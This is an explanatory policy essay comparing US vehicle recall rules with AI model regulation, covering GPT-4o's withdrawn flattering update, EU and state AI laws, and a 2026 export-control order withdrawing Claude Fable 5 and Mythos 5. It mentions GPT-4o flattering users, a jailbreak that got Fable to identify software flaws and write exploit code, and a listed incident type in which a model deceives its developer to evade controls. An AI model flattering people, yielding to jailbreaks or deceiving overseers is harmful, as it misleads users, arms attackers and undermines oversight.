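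Keeping an old model available longer prolongs the risk to users when that model is riskier than its replacement, as GPT-4o was. OpenAI never settled whether GPT-4o was too dangerous for vulnerable people or safe enough to sell. If it thought the model was too dangerous, it shouldn't have restored it to anyone with a subscription and then waited until September to redirect sensitive conversations. Otherwise, it had no need to remove the model overnight.

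## Who must report a fix and who can order a withdrawal

No law required OpenAI to decide whether GPT-4o was too dangerous to sell, so it could leave the question open. Carmakers don't have that freedom in the US. Once a carmaker concludes that a car has a safety defect, it must notify the regulator and the owners by legal deadlines, even if every car already has the fix.

### The carmaker's timetable

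Under NHTSA's rules, a manufacturer has five working days to file a defect report after it decides that a defect affects safety or that a vehicle fails a federal standard. In the report, it identifies the vehicles, estimates how many have the defect, describes the danger and the remedy, and explains how it reached its decision. It must then write to owners within 60 days to explain the risk, offer the remedy for free and tell them how to complain to NHTSA if they don't get it.

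Tesla used all the time allowed in its 2026 rearview camera recall. It filed on the fifth working day after its decision and planned to send its letters on the sixtieth day after filing. The letters were therefore on time, though nearly every car already had the fix. The limit gives manufacturers time to design parts and print letters, and it is no shorter when the remedy is software that takes a day to write.

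If the remedy isn't ready within 60 days, the manufacturer sends an interim letter, then a second one when the remedy is ready. Even software remedies can take months. In February 2026, NHTSA still listed no available remedy for the recall FCA filed in October 2025 for Jeeps that could lose power.

After that, the manufacturer reports how many vehicles it has remedied, quarterly at first and later once a year. A manufacturer that misses any of these duties can now be fined well over $100 million for a related series of violations. In 2014, General Motors paid $35 million, then the maximum, for reporting its ignition switch defect late.

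### A fix the owner already has

The five-day reporting period starts when the company decides there is a defect, so a company could be tempted to send a fix quietly and never make that decision. NHTSA confronted Tesla over this in 2021. In late September, about six weeks after the agency opened its Autopilot investigation, Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. On October 12, NHTSA wrote to ask why Tesla hadn't filed a recall, and requested its technical and legal reasoning if it thought it didn't have to.

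The agency maintained that a manufacturer must file whenever it uses an over-the-air update to reduce an unreasonable risk to safety. The statute supports this because the defect triggers the duty to report, regardless of how the manufacturer repairs it.

Carmakers reasonably object that they improve their safety software all the time, and that they would have a reason to hold improvements back if each one counted as an admission that the old version was defective. The law partly addresses this by requiring a filing for an update that removes an unreasonable risk, but not for one that makes an adequate braking system slightly better. But the carmaker is the first to judge which kind of update it has written, and it has money and reputation at stake.

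NHTSA did not settle in its letter which kind the emergency light update was. Seventeen days later, though, Tesla filed a recall for the 11,728 cars whose collision warnings had misfired. It had already begun sending them a fix.

Filing a recall report is useful even when the repair is already finished. A used-car buyer can enter the car's identification number on NHTSA's website to see whether it still needs the remedy. Other carmakers can learn of a fault that their own software may share. NHTSA gets a fixed list of vehicles and a description of what the remedy should achieve, and it relied on both when it opened its recall query into the Autopilot update. If Tesla had sent that update without a filing, the agency would have had no remedy on record to question.

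### The argument over the word

Elon Musk wrote in February 2023 that calling an over-the-air update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". Tesla's supporters have three decent reasons to agree. Headlines about two million recalled Teslas make people think the cars are all going back to the workshop. The word "recall" covers both a font that is too small and an airbag that can kill the driver. Owners who keep getting letters about fixes their cars have already installed may throw away one that requires them to act.

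In its answer to Sawyer Merritt's petition, NHTSA argued for keeping the word "recall" because people who see it know there was a safety defect. They can't tell that from "software update", since most updates add games or move buttons. A carmaker would also look better than it should if recall counts left out every defect it could fix wirelessly.

Not much in the law depends on the word "recall". The central sections of the vehicle safety statute deal with "notification" and "remedy", so NHTSA could call these cases software recalls, or something else, without changing what a carmaker has to do. A manufacturer can already ask NHTSA to exempt a fault that has no real consequence for safety, as Tesla could have done with its font. The critics' complaint about notification letters is stronger, and the agency has begun to look at it.

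In early November 2026, NHTSA held a meeting called RecallsNext on the future of recalls. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that over-the-air remedies usually reach high completion rates and that NHTSA supervises them the same way as workshop recalls, according to 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), a Chinese news report. But he said the agency was exploring more flexibility in how makers notify owners. Participants also discussed how over-the-air recalls should work for self-driving cars. NHTSA set December 5 as the deadline for public comments.

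A sensible change would be to send paper letters only to owners whose cars haven't confirmed the installation. In the rearview camera recall, Tesla would have needed at most 175 letters instead of 218,868. The other owners should still get a message by email or on the car's screen, because someone who backed into a wall in April may want to know that the camera was faulty. NHTSA would have to trust the cars' reports and should be able to audit them.

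Most of the other measures at RecallsNext were for cars that need a mechanic. About 40% of owners gave inconvenience as a main reason for not completing a recall repair, 网通社 reported. Notices from state motor vehicle departments can sometimes lead to two or three times the repair rate of the maker's own letters. NHTSA therefore announced on November 5 that it is offering states $1.5 million to improve their recall notices (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner*). Dealers and fleet operators can now check up to 100 vehicles at once.

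### How NHTSA forces a recall

NHTSA counts 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025 as "influenced" by the agency, about 11%. But those 102 covered 14.8 million of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled that year, slightly more than half. In 2024, the agency influenced 40 recalls, which covered 30% of the vehicles recalled. Many of the largest recalls therefore follow pressure from the regulator.

To order a recall rather than just influence one, NHTSA must first make an initial decision that a defect exists, publish it in the Federal Register (the US government's official journal), and give the manufacturer the information behind it. The manufacturer and anyone else with an interest in the matter can then respond with evidence and arguments. The agency can make a final decision and order a recall only after this step, and the manufacturer can still challenge the order in court.

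This process is fair to the manufacturer but can be very slow. NHTSA began investigating airbag inflators made by ARC Automotive in 2015 because some had burst and thrown metal at people in the car. It issued an initial decision covering about 52 million inflators in September 2023 and held a public meeting that October. In July 2024, nine years after the investigation began, it still had not issued a final order; it repeated its finding for about 51 million inflators and asked for more comments. Most manufacturers agree to a recall long before this stage, partly because a public finding of defect hurts sales and helps people who are suing them.

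### What an AI developer must report in Europe

No US federal law requires an AI developer to report a defect in a hosted model, or even to announce that it has changed the model. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o mistake voluntarily. It could legally have restored the old version and said nothing, as long as it didn't mislead its customers. The nearest equivalents to the vehicle rules are new laws in the European Union and two US states.

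The EU's AI Act comes closest to a recall law. Its definition of "recall" includes disabling the use of an AI system, so a recall doesn't require returning anything to the developer. If the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell the businesses that use the system, as well as the authorities if the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

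These duties don't normally apply to a general chatbot. Under the Act, they were to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to as late as December 2027 for systems like the ones above.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply on August 2, 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, sets a deadline of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

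The Act doesn't require developers to announce each change to a hosted model. They have to keep their technical documentation up to date, supply some of it to companies that build on the model, and show the rest to the AI Office if it asks. OpenAI could therefore change ChatGPT's personality without telling the public, as long as it met these documentation requirements.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A recall would not retrieve existing copies of a model whose weights are public. The Act calls each of these measures a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

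### California, New York and the April 2025 update

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law has a narrow list of such incidents:

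- someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning roughly that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for instance through a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that clearly raises the catastrophic risk.

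New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach but allows only 72 hours. As amended, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states rely mainly on fines, and neither law creates a procedure for ordering a model off the market.

None of these reporting duties was in force in April 2025, and even if they all had been, OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the flattering update to anyone:

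| Law | Duty applies from | Would it have covered the update? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Only if OpenAI had linked it to a death, serious harm to health or another listed harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally August 2, 2026 | No, unless a customer had built it into a high-risk system |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | No, since flattery isn't on the list |
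| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Almost certainly not, for the same reason |

The EU rule is the most likely to cover a similar case, because it includes harm that a model causes indirectly and doesn't require dozens of victims. If ChatGPT's answers had contributed to one suicide and OpenAI had found out, the incident would have been reportable. But OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for such cases at the time, so it might never have known.

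One provision of the EU's AI Act had been in force since February 2, 2025. It bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes significant harm. OpenAI hadn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, so a regulator would have struggled to call the technique purposeful. The provision also doesn't include a duty to report.

California also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. That might cover some unannounced updates, but OpenAI would presumably have argued that the April update was too subtle to need a report.

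All these laws, apart from the ban, apply only after harm or something close to a disaster. Under vehicle law a defect is enough, so Tesla had to report a slow camera that had hurt nobody. An AI law built the same way would have to define a safety defect in a chatbot, which is much harder than specifying how fast a camera picture must appear. It could start with defects that the developer considers serious enough to roll back. A company that withdraws a model version for safety reasons has already made the judgment that starts the five-day reporting deadline for a carmaker, and a short public filing would take little extra work.

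### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has nevertheless used an export law to force a developer to withdraw hosted models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strict filters against hacking. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations it trusted to use it to defend computer systems.

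At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter came with a threat of prosecution.

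Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. It had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on.

People who used Fable in the app could switch to an older model. Businesses had a harder time because many had built Fable into programs that called it automatically. Anthropic also couldn't give them its usual 60 days' notice. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to look for software that might still send requests to the suspended models, for example through a cloud provider or a setting that always picks the newest version. Organizations that used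 Mythos to find security flaws in their own systems also lost access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

The restriction also did not suit the danger well. It would have allowed an American criminal to use Fable but barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using it to repair the filters. The withdrawal was complete only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

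### A disputed reason

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing. The researchers had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable's filters, and had got the model to identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's, which was that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

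Anthropic later tested eight other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government had the Amazon report and could repeat the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger, since an attacker could have written the same code with a model that stayed on sale.

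The government had a better argument than the one it made in public. Fable contained a more capable model than any of the eight, and only its filters kept ordinary users from the dangerous capabilities. If Amazon's researchers could get past those filters at all within days of the release, someone else might soon find a broader jailbreak. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. That risk would have justified asking for better filters quickly. But the government should have had evidence of a broader jailbreak before ordering a worldwide shutdown on a Friday evening, and nobody has published any.

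In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered questions about the order at a congressional hearing. He wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests the models, had assessed them. S&P Global (2026) also reported him saying that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't need such a review.

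### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a license, effective immediately. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

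Both powers apply to exports, and it isn't clear that using a hosted model counts as an export. When a person in Toronto asks Fable a question, they get text back, while the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside the export rules as long as the user received no underlying code or technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

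Commerce's best reply is that a foreign company could use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities, so access can transfer part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that people can also, with effort, work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs. The essay also points out that the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

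The critics' reading seems better, at least for ordinary users. The government has a stronger case on the weights themselves because, as Rozenshtein notes, a foreign employee who can copy them does receive the technology.

A court might have decided the point after Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. But Congress exempted decisions under the export control law from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, an obstacle a carmaker wouldn't face. That left the company with narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

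### How access came back

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it. Fable stayed off. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique in the Amazon report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI researchers tested the old and new filters and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong, although the government had earlier found the old ones inadequate.

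Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models in a June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On July 1, Anthropic turned Fable back on for users worldwide, 19 days after switching it off. Customers of the outside cloud services had to wait for those services to restore it.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic not only added the new filter but also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was work it was already doing. Still, a company with its main product switched off is in a poor position to refuse, and no statute put the same duties on its competitors. NHTSA also extracts extra promises from carmakers, but it publishes the agreements, as it did with General Motors in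 2014.

### The June order beside a recall order

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak, and Hendrix (2026) used the same word in his title, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order led to a remedy (the new filter) and the public found out, but the procedure had little in common with a vehicle recall. The table also includes the European Commission's new power over general-purpose models.

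| | NHTSA recall order | European Commission measure | Commerce letter of June 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Safety defect or failure to meet a federal standard | Breach of the AI Act or serious concern about a systemic risk | National security and risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Published finding | Initial decision in the Federal Register | Developer must get the exact grounds | None; Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 |
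| Hearing | Maker and public can respond before the final decision | Developer can respond, normally within at least ten working days | No formal hearing, though Sacks says officials first asked Anthropic to act |
| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | Lower the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None named; Anthropic and officials negotiated one |
| Appeal | Federal court, where NHTSA must prove the defect | EU courts | Federal court, on narrow grounds only |
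| Speed | Months or years | Untested; shorter hearing if urgent | Immediate |

NHTSA took 851 days to go from investigating Autopilot to a recall, while Commerce acted three days after Fable's release. If people really had been getting cyber weapons from Fable, NHTSA's procedure would have been too slow to help, because an attacker needs only an afternoon. Some official should be able to suspend a hosted model at once. But the need to act quickly doesn't explain why Commerce withheld its reasons from the company that had to fix the problem, or why it published no finding in the 19 days that followed.

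Regulators have combined an immediate state suspension with a slower federal recall before. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately, and said publicly that it considered the cars unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also told Cruise what it must do to apply for reinstatement. The federal remedy came two weeks later, when Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles through NHTSA.

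Several critics of the June order want something similar for AI. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a statutory review agency that would have to support any restriction with an independently validated finding and a written decision. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and courts could review them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, but calls for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Before the order, Anthropic had also said that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, through a process that protects against arbitrary decisions.

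An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show new models to officials up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out a mandatory license. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order. After the restriction on GPT-5.6, developers will probably not treat the scheme as optional.

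The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who could read it. A carmaker can look up what counts as a defect, how long it has to report one and what NHTSA must prove to force a recall, while an American AI developer can look up very little of the equivalent information. NHTSA's rules can still be slow and fussy, and they produce letters about repairs that nobody needs to make.
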